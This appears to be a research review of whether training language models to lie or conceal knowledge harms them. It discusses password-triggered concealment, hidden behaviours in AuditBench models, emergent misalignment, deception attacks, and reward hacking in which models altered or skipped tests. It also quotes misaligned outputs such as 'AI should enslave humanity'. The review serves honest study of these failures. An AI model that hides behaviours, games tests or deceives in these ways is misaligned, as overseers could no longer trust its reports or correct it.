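Later studies have produced conflicting results about which memories denial damages. In *The impact of lying about a traumatic virtual reality experience on memory* (Romeo, Otgaar and colleagues, 2018), 94 participants experienced a simulated plane crash. The researchers told some of those who had chosen to tell the truth about it to deny certain details. A week later, these participants had worse memory of both the interview and the crash, though details covered in a memory test before the lying seemed to be protected. In *The effects of repeated denials and fabrication on memory* (Battista, Mangiulli and colleagues),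 121 people lied or told the truth about a filmed burglary, either once or four times over about ten days. Overall, repeated lying did not harm memory of the interviews, but repeated denial harmed memory of the burglary, which is the reverse of the original pattern.

Bücken, Mangiulli and Otgaar (2022), in *Simulating denial increases false memory rates for abuse unrelated information*, found no loss of memory for the interview either, but participants who falsely denied information about abuse accepted more misinformation about other parts of the event, though not about the abuse itself. This is the most direct sign in this research that denying one thing can distort what a person says about something else, but it comes from a single experiment, and the other details belonged to the same event.

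The thesis *Do liars come to believe their own lies?* reports that people who lied by inventing stories remembered the truth less well and came to remember some of their lies as true. The size of both effects depended on the type of lie, how often people repeated it and how much time had passed.

### From small lies to larger ones

Garrett and colleagues (2016) tested whether a small lie makes the next one easier, as people sometimes say when describing how a fraud began. Participants looked at pictures of transparent jars of pennies and estimated how much money each jar held. Under the payment rules, an inaccurate estimate could benefit or harm either the participant or an associate, depending on the condition (*Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*). Participants' dishonesty grew over successive trials when they stood to gain, but RealKM (2016) reports that it stayed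 constant when they lied for someone else's benefit. If participants had just become careless during the session, both kinds of error should probably have grown.

Garrett and colleagues also scanned participants' brains. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, declined as self-serving lies accumulated, and a decline from one trial to the next predicted a larger lie on the trial after that. The researchers concluded that people get used to the bad feeling that comes with lying, so the feeling restrains them less. The scans are indirect evidence for this, because amygdala activity is not a measure of guilt.

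Experiments with dice have produced conflicting results. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had 40 people roll a die 90 times under a cup that only they could see into, and report each number. They were promised more money for higher numbers. Honest reports should average 3.5, and always claiming a six would give an average of 6. Reports averaged 3.82 in the first half of the experiment and 3.70 in the second, so exaggeration fell from about 13% to 8% of the maximum possible. This decline just missed statistical significance.

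Reis and colleagues suspected that the payment rules explained the difference. They had promised money for every roll, so participants might have lost interest as their earnings grew. Garrett and colleagues had based the payment on one randomly chosen trial. A second experiment with 46 people compared the two rules and found no difference in lying. Reis and colleagues also had participants memorize letters during each roll. Participants lied less when they had more letters to remember, so the task may have reduced lying.

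*Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* suggests the opposite. The researchers had about 50 people report die rolls in two blocks to test whether pictures of disgusted faces would make them more honest. The pictures had no significant effect, but the average report rose from 3.86 in the first block to 4.08 in the second, or from 14% to 23% of the maximum exaggeration. This rise was incidental to the researchers' question, so they had little reason to look for it.

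The newest evidence favors escalation. In *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) report six experiments in which repeated transgressions could lead people to start cheating continuously. Drawing attention to the self-interest behind their actions made this less likely. But Ariely also worked on the study by Garrett and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent. In the wider literature on dishonesty, 11 of 61 articles that reported several test results contained results too consistently positive to be credible.

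The penny-jar and dice experiments measured how one kind of lie grew when people told it for the same reward in the same session. They can't show whether someone who exaggerates about pennies becomes more likely to deceive a friend or cheat on a tax return. The spread of lying to other situations matters most for concealment training, and it is the part of the slippery-slope idea with the least evidence.

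### Which effects hold up

The best-supported finding is that people think about their secrets more often than they actively hide them, which appeared in repeated surveys of thousands of secrets. The evidence that these thoughts cause harm is mostly correlational. Experiments show that false denials can alter memory, but they come mostly from one group of researchers and conflict over which memories suffer. Some experiments support the claim that dishonesty escalates within a single task, but at least one clearly failed to find this. The claim that people perform worse after concealing something is the most doubtful, though it would be the closest equivalent to a model giving poorer answers on unrelated subjects.

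Some of these mechanisms also have no obvious counterpart in a language model. A model starts each new conversation with the same weights, so fatigue can't carry over from the last one, and it has no idle time in which to dwell on a secret. The changes that lying causes in people's memory and readiness to lie are closer to what training does, because they affect how a person answers later.

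## Effects on fluency, instruction-following and unrelated answers

People usually take longer to lie, but a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, can't slow down in the same way. It sends every token through the same stack of layers, so for a given length of preceding text, it does the same amount of computation to produce "no" whether "no" is true or false. If lying is harder for a model, the difficulty has to show up in other ways. A model that reasons in writing could use more tokens before answering, or a model could make more mistakes. A conflict between the information stored in the model and its answer could also change its internal activations without affecting the answer.

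### Signs of conflict inside the model

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for this kind of internal conflict, first in two sizes of GPT-2, an old and very small language model. Nyoma fine-tuned each one to answer simple factual questions correctly, but to answer wrongly when the word TRIGGER came before the question. A second version, which Nyoma calls a naive liar, learned only the wrong answers. Comparing the two versions helps separate lying from being wrong, which simply comparing lies with honest answers can't do.

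The measure is called residual rank. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for every token, and stacking these lists gives a matrix. Its singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, describe how strongly the matrix extends in each of a series of independent directions. Residual rank is the share that lies outside the strongest $k$ directions:

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

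If the singular values were 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and $k$ were 2, residual rank would be 1 − 12/16, or 0.25. Nyoma set $k$ to 8 and averaged the result over the layers. A higher residual rank means the model's activations spread over more directions, which Nyoma interprets as a sign of competing content.

Nyoma then ran the test on newer models without fine-tuning, using role-play instructions to treat a known fact as false. Nyoma kept only the facts that a model stated correctly when asked plainly. For these models, the last column of the table covers wrong answers caused by a lack of knowledge.

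| Model | Truthful | Lying | Wrong without lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 |

Lies had a higher residual rank than truthful answers on all 40 facts tested in Qwen2.5 7B, all 34 in Phi-3-mini and all 18 in a smaller Qwen model. Made-up answers also scored higher than honest ones in that smaller model (0.208 against 0.176), in a comparison that used different facts for each type of answer, so residual rank partly reflects uncertainty.

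The GPT-2 result may have a simpler explanation. The prompts that produced lies contained an extra word, which could matter because they were short. A matrix can't have more nonzero singular values than it has tokens, so a ten-token prompt has at most two outside the top eight, and each further token can add another. The trigger word might therefore raise residual rank even if the model told the truth. Training a third model to answer correctly after the same trigger would show how much of the difference comes from the word itself. The naive liar may also have known some of the truth, because GPT-2 could have learned some of these facts before any fine-tuning.

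Nyoma did control for length in one of the role-play experiments, with 20 facts and the smaller Qwen model. Padding the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones raised their residual rank from 0.160 to 0.179, which closed about a quarter of the gap with the lies, at 0.238. But the padding was the word "Note:" repeated, which adds tokens without much variety, while the role-play instructions add a whole scenario. An equally elaborate story that ends with an instruction to tell the truth would be a fairer match.

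In a bluffing game, Nyoma told the models either to fool an opponent or to help a teammate, using prompts of similar length, and let them invent their own lies. Qwen2.5 7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3-mini on 11. Every lie had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer about the same fact. This is the best evidence in the study that lying changes a model's internal processing, although the two prompts still gave the model different goals.

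Nyoma also tested whether GPT-2 works out the true answer and then suppresses it, similar to the idea that the truth comes to a liar's mind first. If so, the true answer should be readable in the middle layers, but Nyoma could recover it only 5–15% of the time. The method for reading these layers works poorly on GPT-2, though, so it may have missed true answers that were there.

Even if lying does cause internal conflict, that conflict may not impair the model's other behavior. These experiments measured activations rather than performance, so they don't show whether the higher residual rank makes the model worse at anything. They also involved lies that a trigger or an instruction produced on the spot. A model trained on thousands of examples to deny something might show less conflict, for the same reason that practiced liars sometimes respond faster. Nyoma leaves open whether training could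 remove the signal.

### Unrelated tasks with a secret in the prompt

A more direct test is to give a model a secret, tell it not to reveal the secret, and then ask it for something else. The model gets no extra training, so any change must come from the prompt. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes models that correctly refuse to reveal a secret but still leak some information about it in harmless outputs. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for success) used this leakage to extract full Social Security numbers from agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) examines involuntary leakage in models' writing when the secret is a single word, much like the experiments in which people tried not to think of a white bear.

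Through this kind of leakage, a secret can influence answers on other subjects without necessarily making them worse. A model that is hiding the word "lighthouse" might set a story by the sea, which would not be an error. The influence may also have little to do with secrecy, because any word in a prompt can affect what a model writes next. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would need to compare the model's answers when the prompt contains the word and an instruction to hide it with its answers when the prompt contains the word alone. The same comparison on math or coding questions would test whether secrecy reduces accuracy.

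### Fluency after training to conceal

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, compared models trained to conceal knowledge with models that were only told to. They started with three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each concealing model had to hide what it knew about one subject, such as athletes, wars or philosophy. The trained models learned to answer questions about that subject only after a password. The researchers then asked all the models to write short stories unrelated to the hidden subject.

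They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how hard a language model finds a text to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among five equally likely tokens. As a measure of repetition, they counted unique trigrams, which are different sequences of three words or tokens.

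| Measure | Trained to conceal | Prompted to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (higher is less fluent) | 5.57 ± 5.48 | 4.01 ± 3.95 |
| Unique trigrams (lower is more repetitive) | 228 ± 121 | 314 ± 195 |

On average, the trained models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, but the reported spreads are very large. If they are standard deviations across stories, the averages differ by about 0.33 standard deviations for perplexity and 0.53 for trigrams, so many stories from the trained models were as good as typical ones from the prompted models. A minority of very poor stories would also be pulling the average perplexity up, because perplexity can't fall below 1 and its standard deviation is almost as large as its average.

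The two measures also seem to conflict. Repetitive text is usually easy to predict, so more repetition should lower perplexity, not raise it. Perhaps some stories were repetitive and others incoherent. The trained models may also have written shorter stories, which could explain both results, because a short story has fewer trigrams and gives the scoring model less context. A count of unique trigrams per hundred words would help distinguish these explanations.

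Training probably changed more than fluency. A classifier could distinguish the trained models' stories from the original models' with 98% accuracy, which would be surprising if the only differences were this modest.

The prompted models also conceal a subject, but Ashok and colleagues saw no collapse in their quality. The damage therefore seems to come from the training and not from concealment itself. But the comparison can't show which part of the training is responsible. A matched control model could be trained, for example, to answer questions about athletes in a formal style unless a password came first. If its stories deteriorated just as much, concealment would not be the cause of the damage.

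### How penalizing one answer damages others

The training method may well cause these effects. The models were trained with methods such as DPO, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers, and gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make a given text less likely. Ren and Sutherland showed how lowering one probability can distort the others, and called this the squeezing effect.

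A model assigns a score to each candidate for the next token and converts the scores to probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose that training takes one gradient step to make candidate $u$ less likely. If the step acts directly on the scores, the probabilities change as follows:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} \propto p_i \, e^{\eta p_i} \;\; (i \ne u), \qquad p_u^{\text{new}} \propto p_u \, e^{-\eta (1 - p_u)}$$

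Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\propto$ means that the results are then scaled to sum to 1. In the first expression, which matters most, every other candidate is multiplied by a factor that grows with its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. After the scaling, less likely candidates can end up with lower probabilities than they started with, even though they were not penalized.

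The invented example below treats whole answers as single candidates and uses a step size of 1. In each case, training penalizes the confession.

| Candidate | Confession rare: before | After | Confession common: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock denial | 70% | 81% | 25% | 36% |
| Careful, informative answer | 20% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Joke | 8% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Confession | 2% | 0.4% | 60% | 45% |

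When the confession is common, penalizing it makes all the alternatives more likely. Penalizing a confession that is already rare frees little probability, so although the stock denial gains 11 percentage points, fewer than two come from the confession, and the rest come from the careful answer and the joke. This is why running DPO for too long can make even the desired answers less likely. If the careful answer was marked as good, the training that favors it has to raise its probability by more than the penalty lowers it.

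Repeated steps of this kind concentrate a model's probability on the outputs that were already most likely. This squeezing might also cause stock phrases and repetition in responses to other prompts. That would fit the lower trigram counts among the trained models in *Seamless Deception*, although nobody has shown that squeezing caused them.

Squeezing is especially relevant to concealment training, because researchers often penalize confessions that the model was unlikely to make. For example, the penalized confessions in AuditBench's KTO data came from a different model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that even before KTO, models that had learned their behavior from chat transcripts confessed on only about 9% of test prompts, compared with about 51% for models that had learned it from invented documents. If squeezing does much harm, it should harm the transcript-trained models more. KTO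 may limit the harm, because its penalty weakens once an answer has become much less likely than it was before training.

Mathematically, the squeezing effect does not depend on the topic of the penalized answers, so penalizing rare answers about cooking would squeeze the alternatives in the same way. A control for a concealing model trained with KTO or DPO therefore has to penalize the same number of equally improbable answers. A control given only ordinary supervised training on neutral text would lack the squeezing effect, and researchers would then mistake that effect for a result of concealment.

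### The AuditBench data error

AuditBench at first seemed to show severe damage from KTO. A chat model reads a conversation as one text, with special markers between turns, and has to learn to stop when its own turn ends. Some of the AuditBench models instead went on to make up the user's next message. Of the 2,240 transcripts flagged for this problem, 2,235 came from models trained with KTO, although only half of the models in the collection were trained that way.

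The SFT models accounted for only five of the flagged transcripts, and they seemed to differ from the other models only in how they had learned not to confess. A researcher could easily have concluded that penalizing confessions damages a model's grasp of how conversations work, and the squeezing effect would have been a plausible mechanism.

Almost all of the invented user messages came from an error in the training data, not from concealment or KTO. After the AuditBench team corrected the data and retrained the models, the worst-case rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

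The SFT models matched the KTO models in many ways but learned from differently prepared data, so comparing them couldn't separate the effect of the training method from that of a fault in the data files. A neutral KTO model could have done so if its data had gone through the same preparation. It would also have invented user messages, even though it wasn't trained to conceal anything, and that would have ruled out concealment as the cause.

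After the correction, the team tested three of the retrained KTO models on instruction-following. These models kept 95.4% of the original Llama model's performance. The models sometimes invented facts and went off topic.

The 4.6% loss is modest, and attributing all of it to concealment gives an upper estimate. The true share may be much smaller, or even negative if neutral training would have done more harm. The comparison with the untouched Llama model also includes the effects of the hidden behavior itself and of learning to play PRISM-4. Some hidden behaviors conflict with instructions by design. For example, a model that promotes itself whenever it summarizes a text will probably fail an instruction to include only what the text contains. Three models are also too few to represent the 28 that learned concealment through KTO.

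### What harmless training does to the same model

Another experiment with the same Llama model shows that comparing a trained model with the original can be misleading. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on chat answers and math solutions written by a smaller Qwen model that was better at math. They were studying whether the Qwen model's preference for a certain animal would carry over, and did not train Llama to conceal anything.

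Llama's accuracy on competition math problems fell from 40% to between 15% and 25% within the first ten training steps. It returned to 40% after 30 to 55 steps and rose to about 77% by step 1,000. During the dip, Llama had begun to imitate the Qwen model's long, self-correcting style of reasoning but often couldn't yet use it to reach the right answer. Testing Llama only at step ten would have made the training look severely damaging.

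The experiment also shows that a model can lose points for formatting alone. The test counted an answer only if it appeared between certain tags, and the original Llama left the tags out on 19% of problems. When Prasanna and colleagues accepted answers in other formats, its score rose from 40% to 46%. A model trained to conceal information could lose points the same way if the training changed how it formats answers. A fair test of accuracy should therefore accept correct answers in any reasonable format.

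### Hidden behaviors in ordinary answers

Prasanna and colleagues also found a stranger side effect in AuditBench's own models. They tested only the models that had learned their hidden behaviors from invented documents. They gave these models everyday requests from Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions, and had another model check whether each answer displayed the hidden behavior.

Some behaviors should appear more often than others. Among the SFT models, the rate ranged from about 0.01% of answers, for a model that praises only researchers from the AI company Anthropic, to more than 80%, for a model that always flatters the user. The KTO models displayed their behaviors much more often than the SFT models, including in answers where those behaviors made no sense. One KTO model was trained to show strong concern for animal welfare and to withhold information from users who might harm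 animals. When asked to improve a sentence about a restaurant with good food and high prices, it did so and then added, "have you considered looking into their ingredient sourcing". Other answers were partly incoherent, with invented details and words run together.

The KTO models were trained to hide a behavior, yet they revealed it in reply to unrelated requests. When questioned directly, they confessed in only 0.3% of answers, even under a prompt that demanded honesty about their goals. Both results are possible because the training penalizes talking about the behavior but not displaying it. A model can learn to say that it has no special interest in animals and still bring them up while editing a sentence.

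The training data may help explain why the behavior spreads. The second stage includes 1,000 demonstrations of it, and the document-trained models, unlike the transcript-trained ones, had seen no ordinary conversations in the first stage. Most of their chat examples were therefore either interrogations or displays of the behavior, so they had little chance to learn that a request to edit a sentence is neither an interrogation nor a cue for the behavior. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat, as Cywiński and colleagues did, might prevent the problem.

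The SFT models learned from the same kind of demonstrations, however, so the demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, and something about the KTO stage must have made the behavior spread further. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the KTO models have lost some introspective access to their behaviors, and cite the unnatural answers as evidence. Squeezing could also contribute, if the demonstrations made the hidden behavior one of the model's most likely responses and the penalties on confessions then made it even more likely.

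The comparison between KTO and SFT also can't show how much leakage concealment itself causes. Both groups of models learned to conceal, so subtracting one from the other removes any side effects the two methods share. The comparison can show only that one method causes more leakage than the other. Prasanna and colleagues also report how often the original Llama model shows each behavior, but that isn't a matched control either.

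The data error may also have affected this result. It is unclear whether Prasanna and colleagues used the AuditBench models from before or after the correction. They cite the benchmark with its original list of eight authors, which suggests they used the earlier models, but a citation is weak evidence of which files someone downloaded. The error is known to have caused invented user messages, but it is not known whether it also caused the incoherent answers and the misplaced concern for animals. Running the same Alpaca requests through the corrected models would show whether it did, and would require no new training.

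## How narrow training spreads into broad dishonesty

The hidden behaviors that leaked into the AuditBench models' everyday answers came from their training data. Fine-tuning can also produce behavior that appears nowhere in the training data. Emergent misalignment is the best-known example, and several experiments suggest that the new behavior includes lying.

### The insecure-code experiment

In a study first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. The effect appeared in several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model from Alibaba (Nature Asia, 2026). According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80%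 of the time. The fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original. One such answer, to a request for philosophical reflections, was that AI should enslave humanity.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets for this experiment, each with 6,000 examples, like the insecure set. One contains secure code and tests whether training on code is enough to cause the effect, though it matches the insecure set only loosely, sharing fewer than 5% of its prompts. The other contains insecure code that the user requests for an educational purpose, so the answers are just as flawed but the assistant has a good reason to write them. Neither control is among the 41 datasets that Domingues and colleagues collected because researchers had reported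 that they cause emergent misalignment.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the model and the questions. When Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on the insecure code and asked them eight questions from the original study, the average rate of misaligned answers rounded to zero. The figure is also a poor measure of honesty, because a harmful answer, such as one that recommends enslaving humanity, isn't necessarily a lie. To measure lying, researchers have to compare a model's answer with what the model otherwise treats as true.

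### Honesty under pressure

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) made this comparison with a test called MASK. The model first answers a neutrally worded question, which establishes what it believes, and then responds in a situation that favors a different answer. In one example, the model speaks to customers about a product under investigation for harmful substances. It counts as dishonest if it tells them the product is healthy, because this contradicts its answer to the neutral question. A model that doesn't know the truth therefore doesn't count as lying.

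Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on insecure code, wrong math solutions or bad medical advice. They also trained versions on correct answers in the same three fields. On questions where the prompt supplies the relevant fact, the honesty score was 34.3 after wrong math and 56.9 after correct math. It was 38.0 after bad medical advice and 55.1 after correct advice. In scenarios that call for disinformation, insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but wrong math raised it.

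A second test, DeceptionBench, measures how often a model's written reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer doesn't. The untrained Llama model was deceptive in 26.9% of cases.

| Training data | Correct answers | Subtle errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Math | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medical advice | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Models trained on each flawed dataset deceived more often than models trained on its correct counterpart, but the test is small. Judging from the percentages, each model had fewer than 200 scored answers, so a gap of less than about nine points could easily be due to chance. Only severely wrong medical advice produced a larger gap.

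Hu and colleagues then mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data, as a developer might do by accident. When bad advice made up 1% of the data, Qwen2.5 7B scored 25% lower on MASK's supplied-fact questions than the untrained model, and more than 30% lower than a control trained on the ordinary data alone. These are relative changes, so a 25% drop would take a score from 50 to 37.5. Llama's score fell by only 8%.

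With 2% bad advice, Llama's score was 10% below the untrained model's but about 40% below the control's. This implies that the ordinary data raised Llama's score by about half (0.9/0.6 = 1.5) and that the bad advice wiped out the gain. Comparing Llama only with the untrained model would have missed most of the effect. The drop probably doesn't come from lost ability, because even with 20% bad advice, Llama's accuracy on general-knowledge and math tests stayed within about a point of the control's.

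The DeceptionBench results for these mixtures are less consistent. Llama's deception rate did not rise steadily with the share of bad advice. It was 25.7% after training on ordinary data, 21.1% with 5% bad advice, 30.6% with 30%, and 26.7% with 50%. Qwen's rate rose fairly steadily, from 18.9% for the control to 26.3% with 20% bad advice. The claim that 1% is enough therefore rests mainly on one model and one part of MASK.

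Honesty can also fall in larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, and its MASK score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They compared it with the original model, so the drop includes any effect of fine-tuning in general. Elsewhere in the paper the original model scores 53.6%, so a few of the ten points may come from differences between test runs.

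Herbster and colleagues also raised the misaligned model's score to 79.4% by pushing its activations in a direction associated with honesty that they had found in the original model. Since this direction still worked after the harmful training, that training probably left the model's internal distinction between honest and dishonest answers largely intact and made dishonest answers more likely.

### Deception about chosen topics

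Most of these datasets contain bad advice or bad code, and models trained on them can become dishonest as a side effect. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) instead tried to train models to deceive, but only about one subject. They used GPT-4o to generate 1,500 trivia questions with answers, 300 each on geography, history, science, music and movies, and checked each one by hand. In each version of the dataset, the answers for one subject were misleading and the other 1,200 were accurate. They tested the models on new questions and counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the original model had answered the same question correctly.

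| Model | Deceptive answers on the target subject | On other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 4.4% |

The deception mostly stayed within its subject. The accurate answers probably helped, since they trained the models to be truthful about everything else in the dataset. The remaining 3–5% could be a slight spread of deception or ordinary mistakes introduced by fine-tuning. Comparing the results with those of a model trained on 1,500 accurate answers would help distinguish these explanations. The published version of the study (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2026, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks*) reports that targeted deception also works for high-stakes and ideologically charged subjects.

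In a separate experiment, Vaugrante and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 misleading answers to random trivia questions, with no accurate answers included. They then gave the models 150 prompts designed to draw out offensive content, and an automatic classifier scored the most toxic of ten responses to each prompt. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some answers were plainly bigoted, including one that attributed the lower grades of Black students to Asian students being "naturally smarter".

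Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models generalized from false facts to distorted norms. But they compared the trained models only with the originals, so the cause could be fine-tuning itself, which other researchers have found can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. The models trained on trivia also gave very short answers, which may have raised their toxicity scores. The classifier scored each prompt together with its response, and a one-line answer leaves out qualifications that might make a loaded question seem less toxic. Training the same models on 100 accurate trivia answers of similar length would test both explanations.

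### Cheating without broad misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a case in which deception spread but general malice did not. They studied reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its training objective to earn reward without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that passed tests by cheating, for example by skipping the tests or hardcoding the expected results. They also studied a version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because its grader didn't detect when it altered the tests. By the end of training, it tried to cheat about 80% of the time. A control model given the same tasks and a stricter grader almost never cheated.

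None of these models gave a misaligned answer on Wang and colleagues' main test, which checks answers for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. The researchers therefore ran three more tests. In the first, the model gets questions it could answer only with tools it doesn't have, and the test checks whether it confidently answers anyway. In the second, the model has a chance to remove a safety check to make a system more efficient. The third checks whether the model invents facts about events after its training data ends. The cheating models did worse than their controls on all three, except that the cheating o3-mini did not invent more facts than its control. During o3-mini's training, false claims to have used tools rose in the cheating model and fell in its control.

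This is some of the strongest evidence that dishonesty can spread on its own. The controls show that coding practice alone didn't cause it, and a developer who ran only the main test would have missed it. Like concealment training, reward hacking rewards a model for giving a false impression. A cheating model presents a failed task as a success, much as a model trained to conceal presents itself as having no hidden behavior. But none of Wang and colleagues' training rewarded a model for denying that it had cheated.

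### Three explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas, the characters that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. They looked for these personas with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted the strongest candidates from the misaligned models' activations to see whether misalignment decreased.

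The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. The training rewards bad advice about cars, and strengthening such a character makes that advice more likely, along with the character's other bad habits. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

Betley and colleagues emphasize the intent that the training data imply. A simplified calculation shows why intent could matter. Suppose fine-tuning works like a detective who infers a character from the answers, updating the odds with each one:

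$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{expert} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{expert})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{expert})}$$

If a malicious programmer writes insecure code half the time and an honest expert does so 2% of the time, each insecure answer multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 25. After five answers, those odds have grown by a factor of almost ten million. But if the user asked for insecure code for a class, the expert would write it too, so the odds wouldn't change. The intent account therefore predicts that the same flawed answers will cause much less misalignment when the prompt gives an innocent reason for them. The educational control follows this logic, as does a technique called inoculation prompting.

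Wang and colleagues' experiments with human-written data offer some support. They trained GPT-4o on insecure functions from public software projects and on wrong solutions to math problems, both presumably written by mistake. Compared with good human answers, this flawed data caused only a small and inconsistent increase in misalignment, and it hardly activated the toxic persona. The comparison is imperfect because training on human data also made the models less coherent, and some of the answers counted as misaligned were borderline incoherent.

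Subtly wrong advice also caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, but this result is harder to interpret. If a subtle error looks like an honest mistake, the intent account predicts the opposite. But absurd advice may look like a joke and a plausible falsehood like an attempt to deceive, in which case the account predicts this result. Because the account can explain either result, this one does little to support it.

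In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues ask why training doesn't settle on the narrow behavior. According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the work, different fine-tuning runs end up with the same internal representation of general misalignment. This general solution fits the training data better than a narrow one and survives disturbances better. "Give bad advice" may be easier to learn than "give bad advice, but only about cars", because every example in a dataset about cars pushes the weights toward bad advice and none pushes them back on other subjects.

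If this account is right, good examples from outside the target area should keep the damage from spreading. Vaugrante and colleagues' results fit, because training on their 1,200 accurate answers penalized general deception. Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers on the same subject, and saw misalignment only when at least 25% of health answers or 75% of code answers were bad. Hu and colleagues' finding that 1% bad data lowered Qwen's honesty seems to conflict with this, but they used general instruction data, which may have contained little to oppose the bad medical advice. They also measured lies under pressure, which may appear at lower proportions of bad data than open malice does. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became more active with as little as 5% bad data, well below the share at which misaligned answers appeared.

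The general solution may withstand random disturbances, but a little training in the opposite direction can still undo it. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

These explanations overlap. A persona could be what spreads, intent could determine which persona the data strengthen, and ease of learning could explain why the model learns a persona rather than a narrow rule. Their predictions differ most clearly when the answers stay the same but their apparent purpose changes.

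### Eight behaviors and matched controls

Domingues and colleagues argue that nobody has been able to test the explanations against each other, because each rests on different data, models and training methods. Their benchmark, EMERGE, applies one procedure to eight open models and 13 flawed datasets. It scores eight kinds of bad behavior on 3,202 test items and leaves out items on any subject that the training data covered. For 12 of the datasets, the control consists of the same prompts with good answers. The score for each behavior is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that fine-tuning uses up:

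$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the rate of the bad behavior. If a model deceives on 60% of items before training and 80% after, the rate has risen by 20 of a possible 40 points, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. A negative score means the model improved. The last column below is the average of the raw changes in rate that Domingues and colleagues report for the eight models.

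| Behavior | Δ after flawed data | Δ after matched control | Plain rise after flawed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 21 points |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 19 points |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 21 points |
| Anti-human attitudes | 0.232 | 0.002 | 23 points |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 21 points |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 16 points |
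| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 11 points |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 | 5 points |

The control models changed little on most behaviors, so the flawed answers caused nearly all of the damage. This makes EMERGE the best evidence that training on false or harmful answers can cause dishonesty on other subjects. General loss of ability explains little of the damage, because the models trained on flawed data lost only 1.4 percentage points on capability tests, while their controls gained 0.1.

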